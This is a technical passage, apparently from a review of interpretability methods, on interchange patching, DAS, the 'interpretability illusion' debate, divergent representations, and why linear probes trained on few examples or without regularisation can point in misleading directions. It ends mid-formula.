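Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant because it is zero on every input but has an output weight of 2, and the third carries x to the output.

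Suppose the network is running on x = 1 and the patch takes its value from a run on x′ = 5.

| Patch along | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the value along the direction is 1/√2 on the first input and 5/√2 on the second. The patch multiplies the direction by the difference, 4/√2, and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the first input's hidden state. For any two inputs, the patched hidden state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

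The last two patches have the same effect on the output for every pair of inputs, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from the output alone. But after the last patch, the third unit still holds the old input, and the new answer comes through a unit that is always zero when the network runs unpatched.

### Choosing the right name in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in GPT-2 Small, a real language model from 2019. The model has to complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. For example, the right completion of "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to" is "Mary". An earlier study had traced how the model does this. At the last token, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream a signal that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10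 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

The layer-8 MLP (multilayer perceptron) sits between these two groups of heads. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. In GPT-2 Small, it expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden values and applies a nonlinear function to each. An output matrix, W_out, then maps the result back to 768 numbers, which are added to the stream. The earlier study found no significant contribution from this MLP, so a direction there that seemed to carry the order of the names would be suspect.

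Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP's hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The sentences in each test pair differed only in the order of the two names in the first clause. A successful patch would make the model give the repeated name a higher probability than the other name. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not appear in the DAS training data.

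Makelov and colleagues then split the MLP direction into two parts. One lies in the *null space* of W_out, the set of directions that the matrix maps to zero, so changes there cannot affect the rest of the model. The other lies in the *row space*, the set of directions perpendicular to the null space. The residual stream has no such null space, because the later components together read all of it. As a stand-in for the row space, they used the 192 dimensions that the three name movers read to compute their attention.

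The first column of figures gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. The second column gives the share of predictions that flipped to the wrong name.

| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
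| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Replacing everything in the MLP made the model slightly more confident of the right name, while replacing one direction removed almost half of its confidence. Removing the null-space part of that direction, which can do nothing by itself, reduced the effect by about 71 per cent. The corresponding correction reduced the residual-stream direction's effect by only about 9 per cent, and that effect was close to the effect of replacing the whole activation.

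Other measurements fit the same explanation. The null-space part of the MLP direction separated the two name orders much better than the row-space part did. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the formula predicts. Along the direction that matters most to the name movers, the MLP's output hardly depended on name order in unpatched runs but depended on it strongly after the patch. Learning 100 directions instead of one did not solve the problem. Patching them reduced the logit difference by 62 per cent, but by only 17 per cent when Makelov and colleagues separated the null-space and row-space parts and patched them independently.

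In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the hidden values of an MLP with random weights, then added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one in the real MLP. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the success of such a patch can't be evidence that a layer has learned about them.

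There is also evidence that the model uses the residual-stream direction. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the four heads from the earlier study wrote different values along it for the two name orders. Using the same training objective, DAS therefore found one direction that the model uses and another that it apparently does not.

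### Why an MLP is a likely place for this

An MLP's output matrix W_out maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. Suppose that an earlier component writes a feature to the residual stream along some direction r, a later component reads it from r, and an MLP between them has no role in the task. Makelov and colleagues argue that the MLP's hidden values will usually contain both a direction that varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output and a direction that can affect the output but barely varies with the feature.

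The dormant direction exists because W_out can produce any vector in the residual stream. Some direction u in the hidden values therefore satisfies W_out u = r, so moving the hidden values along u writes to r as the earlier component does. Since the MLP does not normally contribute to the task, its activations along u should change little when the feature changes.

The disconnected direction exists because the MLP takes its input from the same residual stream that carries the feature, so the feature passes into the MLP's hidden values whether or not the MLP uses it. The nonlinear function could in principle scramble the feature, but in GPT-2 Small it mostly adds noise, and a linear probe can still recover the feature from the null-space part of the hidden values alone.

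If this is right, an MLP's position matters more than what it has learned, and patching will appear to find the feature in every MLP between the two components. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in only two settings, so the claim that it is common is a prediction. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because it is a bottleneck for everything that earlier layers contribute at that token position. Inflated effects can still occur at a bottleneck, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found at the last layer's output.

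### The link to editing facts

The second setting was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. Makelov and colleagues took pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" and trained a separate direction in an MLP's hidden values for each pair. Patching along this direction very often made the model give the other landmark's city. Patching the whole MLP activation, or only the direction's row-space part, had a negligible effect.

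This matters for ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the output matrix of one MLP. It replaces W_out with W_out + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. This *rank-one edit* adds (b·h)a to the MLP's output for hidden values h, so it depends only on the component of h along b and changes the output only along a. Later work found that ROME can succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

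Makelov and colleagues prove that every interchange patch along one direction has a matching rank-one edit. Let h_A be the hidden values on the Eiffel Tower prompt and h_B those on the Colosseum prompt. The patch along d adds

a = (d·h_B − d·h_A) W_out d

to the MLP's output. Any b with b·h_A = 1 then gives an edit that adds exactly the same vector on the Eiffel Tower prompt, because (b·h_A)a = a. The edit is permanent and applies at every token, unlike the patch, but in their tests this made a negligible difference to the results.

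The reverse holds approximately. In layers 20 to 35, a modified one-direction intervention closely reproduced ROME's edits. When Makelov and colleagues removed the intervention's null-space part, it achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. A rank-one edit can thus work by activating a dormant direction in an MLP that has never stored the fact. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stored the fact, though this is not a flaw in ROME as an editing tool, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

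### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, who had helped to develop DAS, and colleagues reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), they describe the effects as "simply discoveries about distributed representations". The inputs determine how activations vary, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid the null space of the next weights. A good direction for a feature can therefore have a large null-space component.

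They demonstrate this on the three-unit network, where everyone agrees that the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and its null-space part is (0, −0.4, 0.8). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching along the third unit gives an output of 5. Patching with the row-space part alone gives 1.8, only 20 per cent of the way from 1 to the intended 5. By the test that counted against the MLP direction, the third unit would therefore be an illusion, even though it carries the signal.

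The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, leaves 40 per cent of its effect, so it scores higher on the test than the signal unit. These figures depend on using the row-space part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define their corrected patch along the line that this part spans, which amounts to rescaling the part to length one. Rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. Both directions become (0, 2, 1)/√5 and keep 100 per cent of their effect. Neither version of the test can pick out the signal unit in this network. In GPT-2's MLP, the row space has 768 dimensions instead of one, so the rescaled test can distinguish between directions, but a large drop still needs supporting evidence.

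A deeper objection is that the choice of axes in the hidden layer is arbitrary, as it is in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues themselves give a rotation after which (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the unit that carries the signal, while one of the other two units is disconnected and the other is dormant. This rotation swaps the roles of the two directions, since the original signal unit becomes a mixture of the disconnected unit and the dormant one, with weights of −0.82 and 0.58.

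Wu and colleagues compare the network to the sum x − x + x, which can be read as copying its input in two ways. The hidden state contributes x to the output along (1, 1, 0)/√2, −x along (1, −1, 0)/√2, and x along the third unit. Either the third unit carries the signal and the other two contributions cancel, or (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries it and the other two cancel. For a linear network, we cannot choose between these descriptions from the output. Nonlinear changes of coordinates would allow even more descriptions.

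Makelov and colleagues accept this about the small network but not about GPT-2. A rotation that made the MLP direction a natural carrier of the signal would have to mix the MLP's hidden values with the residual stream, and they regard the boundaries between components as meaningful because attention heads and MLPs tend to serve different functions. They concede that the MLP could contain two subspaces that carry the order of the names and cancel each other, but they think this unlikely because the cancellation would have to be nearly perfect, apparently in every MLP between a component that writes the signal and one that reads it. The random-weight experiment supports their view, since training can't have produced a cancelling mechanism in a layer that was never trained.

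The third objection is that the patch had too little effect. GPT-2 solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time, but the patch along the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of predictions. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. They usually measure the share of predictions that change as intended, and by that measure, they argue, nobody would have thought the direction represented name order. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction when the probabilities barely change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by half.

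That example is far from GPT-2's actual behaviour, however. The right name started with an average lead of about 3.3 logits, or odds of about 27 to 1. Cutting that lead by 46.7 per cent lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change but leaves the answer the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a task, so changing one seldom flips the answer, but changing three with this effect would. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a successful patch. The MLP direction would not have misled a researcher who requires flipped answers, but it might have misled one who measures contributions to the logits.

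Patching did flip the model's answers in the factual-recall experiment, but Wu and colleagues object to the experiment's design. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and it would probably not work for any other facts. This is a strong objection to treating these directions as representations of facts, though it doesn't affect the algebra that links patches to edits.

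The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who led the work that introduced DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the directions they learned in the residual stream flipped about 70 per cent of predictions, while those they learned in the MLP flipped about 4 per cent. They too concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about name order.

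Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce the right change in the output through a component whose own activations do not produce it. Wu and colleagues showed that a large null-space part does not by itself make a direction wrong, and that the small network has no single correct description. Whether to call the MLP direction an illusion or a latent causal structure depends on whether an explanation should respect the boundaries between components. Neither label changes what the patch is evidence for, because the unpatched model gets almost nothing towards this task from the layer-8 MLP.

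### Patches that leave the natural range of activations

No input to the small network produces the hidden state (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such states *divergent* and study when they matter.

Patching can easily cause divergence. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the patched axes avoids this. Grant and colleagues found that, in language models with seven or eight billion parameters, patching with a difference of means, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder and patching with a version of DAS all moved activations away from their natural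 distribution.

They call divergence *harmless* when it doesn't affect later computation, as when the activation moves within the null space of the next weights. They call it *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the patch. The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 causes harmless divergence along the first unit and pernicious divergence along the second.

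Even a direction computed without training, such as the difference between two class means, can do this. Grant and colleagues built a small network that takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, passes them to three units that output zero unless their input is positive, and assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is positive. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and stays at zero on all natural inputs. The difference between the means of the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to one class-B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at zero but the third rises to 0.5, so the network assigns the input to class A entirely through a unit that class-A inputs never activate. For the other class-B activation, the same patch works through the first unit, which some class-A inputs do activate, so whether a patch works through a unit the model normally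 uses can depend on the input.

A direction can also mislead without having a dormant part. In another example, the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and the first two values are always equal on natural inputs. The second value varies with the input and directly affects the output, but the first value always cancels that effect on natural inputs. Changing the second value alone, from 1 to 3 in the activation (1, 1, 1, 1), turns the output from 1 to −1. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in practical models.

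Whether divergence between patched and natural activations is harmful depends on the goal. A hidden pathway is acceptable if the goal is only to control a model, but not if it is to explain the model's ordinary behaviour. Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same feature values. Small penalties did not reduce accuracy. They stress that hidden pathways can remain even when divergence is smaller, and they offer no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

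Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this question testable by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. Switching the pathways off after a successful patch shows whether its success depended on them.

DAS found these pathways readily. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. The pathways supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes, depending on the model and pathway. On a task about singular and plural verbs, they did so in at most 7 per cent of successes in GPT-2 but in up to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Because the pathways were planted, these figures show how DAS behaves when an easy shortcut exists but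 don't measure how often trained models contain one.

Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not reveal which successes depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, because those successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen had better results when they restricted each neuron later in the network to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed single neurons out of range, but it often failed when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

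In GPT-2, at least 98.5 per cent of the patch's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on the planted pathways. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5 per cent, and the patch still succeeded in 87 to 89 per cent of cases. With this penalty against the shortcut, DAS could therefore find the model's own mechanism.

Liu and Chen also applied their neuron-range check to the models without planted pathways. At most 0.8 per cent of successful standard patches, including those along DAS directions, relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. They then prevented DAS from using the direction it had first found or the direction of greatest variance. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples, and none of those 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range neurons, which suggests that the genuine signal spans several directions. In Qwen2.5-7B,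 however, about 30 per cent of restricted DAS successes on the verb task relied on such neurons, all of them at the last token.

The low rate for standard patches is reassuring only about hidden pathways with out-of-range neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of these cases but at most 2.6 per cent of those with unnatural combinations. Liu and Chen also patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect the fewest problems, so their result does not show how often patches inside an MLP work through directions the model does not use.

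## Does a probe trained on few examples find one definite direction?

Many researchers fit a probe to labelled activations, often only a few hundred, and patch along the probe's weight vector. A language model's activations usually have thousands of dimensions, so a great many weight vectors fit a dataset this small equally well. The fitting method returns one of them, and the outcome of the patch can depend on which one.

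### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe with weight vector w predicts the label of an activation h as w·h. To fit n examples exactly, w must satisfy n equations, one for each example. If the activations have D dimensions, n is smaller than D, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, an exact fit w always exists. For any vector u perpendicular to all n activations, (w + u)·h equals w·h on every example, so w + u also fits exactly.

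The vectors u form a space of D − n dimensions. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the weight vector w is free in 3,896 dimensions, and a probe with a constant term has one more free dimension. The examples determine w only within the 200-dimensional space they span.

Classification leaves even more freedom, because the probe only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. If a weight vector does this with no example on the boundary itself, so does every vector close enough to it. This holds even when n is larger than D, as long as some flat boundary separates the two classes.

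Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how often a linear boundary can separate labelled points. For points in D dimensions in general position, meaning that no D of them are linearly dependent, a boundary through the origin can separate every labelling of up to D points and exactly half of the labellings of 2D points. In high dimensions, the separable share drops abruptly around 2D points. In 4,096 dimensions, an approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives about 98 per cent of labellings for 8,000 points, 50 per cent for 8,192 and 1 per cent for 8,400. Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training examples is therefore no evidence that the activations contain the feature, since a probe could have separated the same examples with randomly assigned labels.

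In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic regression probes on ResNet50, an image classifier, for 148 concepts such as "dog" and "car". Each probe was trained on 50 images with its concept and 50 without, and all 148 separated their training images perfectly. In that case, unregularised logistic regression has no best weight vector, because making a separating vector longer always reduces the loss. The direction then depends on the fitting algorithm, so two researchers with the same images and loss function could report different directions for "dog". Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, while Adam arrives at significantly different weights.

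Regularisation removes the ambiguity by adding a preference among the possible fits. Ridge regression, the most common form, adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w. As λ shrinks towards zero, ridge regression picks the shortest exact fit, which has no component perpendicular to the examples. Setting that component to zero is a sensible default, but it is a convention, because the examples contain no information about that component.

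### How the choice of fit changes a patch

Suppose a probe is trained on two activations, (1, 1, 0) with the label +1 and (−1, 1, 0) with the label −1. An exact fit requires a first weight of 1 and a second weight of 0. The third coordinate is zero in both examples, so (1, 0, c) is a perfect probe for any number c.

Now suppose the model's output is the third coordinate. A researcher runs the model on the second point and patches in the first point's value along the probe's direction. The two points differ by (2, 0, 0), and the unit vector along the probe is (1, 0, c)/√(1 + c²), so their values along it differ by 2/√(1 + c²). Moving one unit along the probe changes the output by c/√(1 + c²). The interchange patch therefore changes the output by the product of these two quantities, 2c/(1 + c²).

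| c | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| −1 | (0, 1, −1) | −1 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 1, 0.6) | 0.6 |

Four probes make identical predictions on the data, but patching along their directions leads to four different conclusions about the feature: that it has no effect on the output, raises it, lowers it, or raises it by a smaller amount.

The shortest fit has c = 0, and patching along it leaves the output at 0, as does replacing the whole activation. But choosing the shortest fit works for these two examples only by coincidence. A third example, (0, 0, 1), would force c to be 1 if its label were +1 and −1 if its label were −1. If the feature appears in the third coordinate on unsampled inputs, the shortest fit misses the only coordinate that affects the output. The difference of means has the same limitation, because it is a weighted sum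 of the examples and so lies in their span.

### High accuracy along the wrong direction

Researchers normally test a probe on examples it was not trained on. This catches a probe that has only memorised its training set, but a probe can pass the test while pointing far from the true direction.

Suppose the averages of two classes are 8 units apart in a 4,096-dimensional space, and activations scatter around their class average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A researcher estimates the difference of means from 50 examples per class. Each estimated average has an error variance of 1/50 in every coordinate, so their difference has an error variance of 0.04 per coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, this adds up to about 164, so the error is about 12.8 units long, which is longer than the 8-unit gap between the averages.

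A random error in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so the estimated difference has a length of about √(64 + 164) = 15.1. Its cosine similarity with the true difference is 8/15.1, or 0.53, an angle of 58 degrees.

The estimated direction still classifies about 98 per cent of new examples correctly. The class averages are 8 × 0.53 = 4.24 standard deviations apart along it, so a boundary halfway between them is 2.12 standard deviations from each.

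The error in the direction weakens a patch much more than it lowers classification accuracy. If the model reads the feature along the true direction, an interchange patch along the estimated one has on average 28 per cent of the full effect on new examples. This is the product of two factors of 0.53, one for how far the inputs differ along the estimated direction and one for how strongly the output responds to it. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take about 550 examples per class, while accuracy would rise by less than two percentage points. Activations in real models don't scatter equally in every direction, so these figures will differ, but accuracy can still level off long before the direction is accurate.

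The true direction is unknown in practice, but a researcher can check whether a second sample yields a similar direction. In this example, two estimates from separate samples of 50 examples per class would have a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with each other.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on sentiment in four language models. They used pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They chose a layer using ten of the topics, then repeatedly split the other fifteen into two groups, computed a difference of means from each group and measured the cosine similarity between the two. With last-token activations, the average similarity was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

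Logistic probes predicted sentiment better than chance in every language. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, the probe for Yoruba was right 62.5 per cent of the time at a layer where the two half-sample directions had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A probe can therefore predict somewhat better than chance even when its direction is unstable, though the accuracy here is lower than the 98 per cent in the calculation above. The cosine similarity is also uncertain, since it ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 when Said and colleagues divided the topics differently.

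The agreement r between two halves also gives a rough estimate of how accurate the full sample's direction is. If the errors in the two halves are independent and equally large, the full sample's direction has a cosine similarity of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the one that unlimited data would give, which is 0.43 for r = 0.10 and 0.96 for r = 0.87. Said and colleagues use the same correction when they compare native and translated texts, but warn that its assumptions may not hold for these activations.

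High agreement does not show that a direction represents the intended feature, either. In the model AfroLlama, with averaging over tokens, the Yoruba directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.94 at the layer where they agreed most. But the direction at that layer was almost identical to one that separated long messages from short ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.997.

More data cannot fix this kind of error, because the unwanted property is present in every sample. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how much it can affect a probe. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept, such as "horse", and collected 50 images without horses that the probe classified as horses. They then trained a second probe to separate these images from other images without horses. None of the second probe's training images contained a horse, yet across the 148 concepts, such probes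 detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary ones. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62. Much of what the ordinary probe for "horse" had learned was therefore probably the surroundings in which horses appear.

A linear probe can decode accurately even from an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two random numbers through fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network with random weights. Once the network was about a hundred units wide, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. They also measured how much of the variation in the activations the two numbers could linearly explain. This was about 20 per cent for wide random networks and 99 per cent for a network trained to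 make the numbers readable while keeping its weights small, a difference that the probe alone could not detect. However, a low percentage does not rule out that a network uses the numbers, since the network may also have to represent many other things.

### Why unregularised probes favour quiet directions

When there are more examples than dimensions, least-squares regression has a single best solution. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found in *Pretty Linear Liars* that this solution can still be useless for patching. They studied regression probes, which predict a number such as a year instead of a class.

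Their explanation describes activations by their principal components. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and the values along different components are uncorrelated. In these coordinates, a ridge regression splits into a separate problem for each component. If z is an activation's value along one component and f is the target, both measured from their averages, the component's weight w minimises the sum of (wz − f)² over all n examples, plus λw². Setting the derivative to zero gives

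w = cov/(σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of z with f, and σ² is the variance of z. With λ = 0, this is the weight in ordinary, unregularised regression.

A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it in any finite sample. The typical size of this accidental covariance is σ times the target's standard deviation, divided by √n, where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along the component. Unregularised regression divides the covariance by σ², so the weight is proportional to 1/σ and grows without limit as σ approaches zero. The penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor at or above λ/n.

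Suppose we have 8,000 examples, a target with a standard deviation of 1, and two components, only one of which is related to the target.

| Component | Variance | Covariance | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Quiet and unrelated | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00011 |

Without the penalty, the probe's direction is 77 degrees away from the related component. This barely affects its predictions, because the quiet component typically contributes only 1.12 × 0.01, about a hundredth of the target's standard deviation. But if the model uses only the related component, an interchange patch along the probe has about 5 per cent of the effect of a patch along that component. With the penalty, the probe points almost exactly along the related component.

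Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B on the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompts had the form "[name] was born in 19", and the probes read the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. The patch replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the decade the model predicted after the patch and the second person's real decade. The probe loss is the probe's squared error on the data used to fit it. For DAS, this loss comes from a regression on the value along the learned direction.

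| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The intervention loss without any patch was also 13.7, so the probe that fitted the data best had no useful effect. The ridge probe did nearly as well as DAS, which was trained by gradient descent on the patch itself. The unregularised fit was unique because there were almost twice as many prompts as dimensions, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked.

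Testing this probe on new people would have shown that it overfits. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts, its loss rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

Held-out data gave no such warning in their other experiment, on a toy transformer with four layers and 64-dimensional activations. The transformer predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends on the probability of each state given the symbols so far. The probes estimated these three probabilities from the activations. Because the probabilities can also be calculated exactly, the correct effect of any patch is known.

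Emneby and colleagues used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so their data had no sampling error. The unregularised probe had about a fortieth of the ridge probe's error, but steering with it had almost no effect on the output. Its intervention loss was 0.214, about 110 times the ridge probe's 0.00195. The loss for DAS was 0.00188. When they held out some of the sequences, the unregularised probe still predicted about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, and steering with it still failed.

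More data could not help in the toy case because the misleading covariances did not come from sampling. One component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5 per cent of the unregularised probe's squared weights. Emneby and colleagues leave open why a component with so little variance is related to the target. Variation this small could come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which would carry information about the input but serve no purpose in the network.

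These patches moved activations only as far as natural changes in the feature do, which is a tiny distance along a quiet direction. A much larger push might change the output, but dormant directions can also produce that kind of effect. Emneby and colleagues tested whether the unregularised probe's components, which were ineffective individually, could be effective in combination. They restricted DAS to the 100 components with the largest weights in Llama, and it found no effective direction there either.

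The weight ridge regression gives a principal component depends on the component's covariance with the target as well as its variance. The best ridge direction in Llama had a variance of 3.8 and put little weight on the top principal component, whose variance was 25,570. As the penalty λ grows very large, each component's weight becomes proportional to its covariance with the target, so a component unrelated to the target gets almost no weight however much it varies.

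The formula explains why unregularised probes fail, but it does not guarantee that regularisation will fix them. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by picking, from about a dozen values, the one with the lowest intervention loss. The usual criterion, predictive accuracy, might have selected a different probe. Even the best ridge probe only halved the intervention loss in Llama, and the language-model evidence covers one feature in one model. A probe's closeness to a DAS direction is also imperfect evidence that the model uses the probe's direction, because DAS can also go wrong.

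The results show that a failed patch along a single probe proves little. A researcher who had tried only the unregularised probe might have concluded that no direction at layer 8 of Llama carries the birth year to the output, when patching along another probe fitted to the same activations shows that one does. The same problem could explain why pushing along a perfectly accurate truth probe did not make the model more truthful in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

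A method that uses no labels has a similar weakness. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that represents truth by training a probe on statements and their negations, so that the two probabilities in each pair add up to one. A second term in its loss rewards confident answers. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed the second term and found that average accuracy on five datasets fell from 87–100 per cent to 60–70 per cent. Along a direction where the activations hardly vary, both probabilities stay near one half and so add up to one automatically. Restricting the search to the space spanned by the training examples helped little, because that space also contains directions with little variation.

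### Probe weights or the difference of means?

A probe's weights and the difference of means estimate different things, even with unlimited data, because the vector that best recovers a feature need not be the one along which the network adds it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) drew this distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, long before Garg and colleagues drew it for language models. They call the weights that extract a signal a *filter*, and the vector of how strongly the signal appears in each measurement a *pattern*.

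A measurement that contains no signal can even get the larger weight. In one of their examples, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first coordinate. The noise in the two coordinates is correlated, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first, so its weights are proportional to (1, 2). Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone.

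Suppose a model reads only the first coordinate, and the two class averages differ by 3 in that coordinate and not at all in the second. An interchange patch along (1, 2) between the averages moves the first coordinate by 0.6 and the second by 1.2.

Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern for a single filter w is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements. In the example, Σ includes the variation between the classes and has the rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying Σ by the filter (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which correctly points along the first coordinate. When a least-squares probe predicts two classes, this conversion always gives the direction of the difference between the class means.

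A researcher with a language model can test a probe's weights by changing the model's activations, which brain researchers could not do with their recordings. Fabien Roger, then at the organisation SaferAI, made an early attempt in a blog post on how GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, represents gender. He made interchange patches between pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards its prediction for the sentence that supplied the patched value.

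Directions from ordinary probes did badly, almost as badly as the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". RLACE, which looks for the direction whose removal makes the classes hardest to separate linearly, worked relatively well, and it was the only one of these methods to generalise to harder sentences. Roger's method used gradient descent to optimise the patch directly, much as DAS does, and did slightly better than RLACE.

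The training data may explain part of the probes' failure. Roger wrote only five sentence templates, with many ways of filling them in, and treated each token position as a separate example, so the examples were far from independent. Ordinary probes did better in GPT-2.

He later added a note saying he had become less enthusiastic about his method. It worked much less well on sentences made by swapping names and pronouns in ordinary web text, where difference-of-means methods still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also failed to reduce bias consistently on standard tests. These doubts concern the direction he had optimised for patching and don't change the poor results of the ordinary probes.

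Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between the two extremes. Their formula is

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

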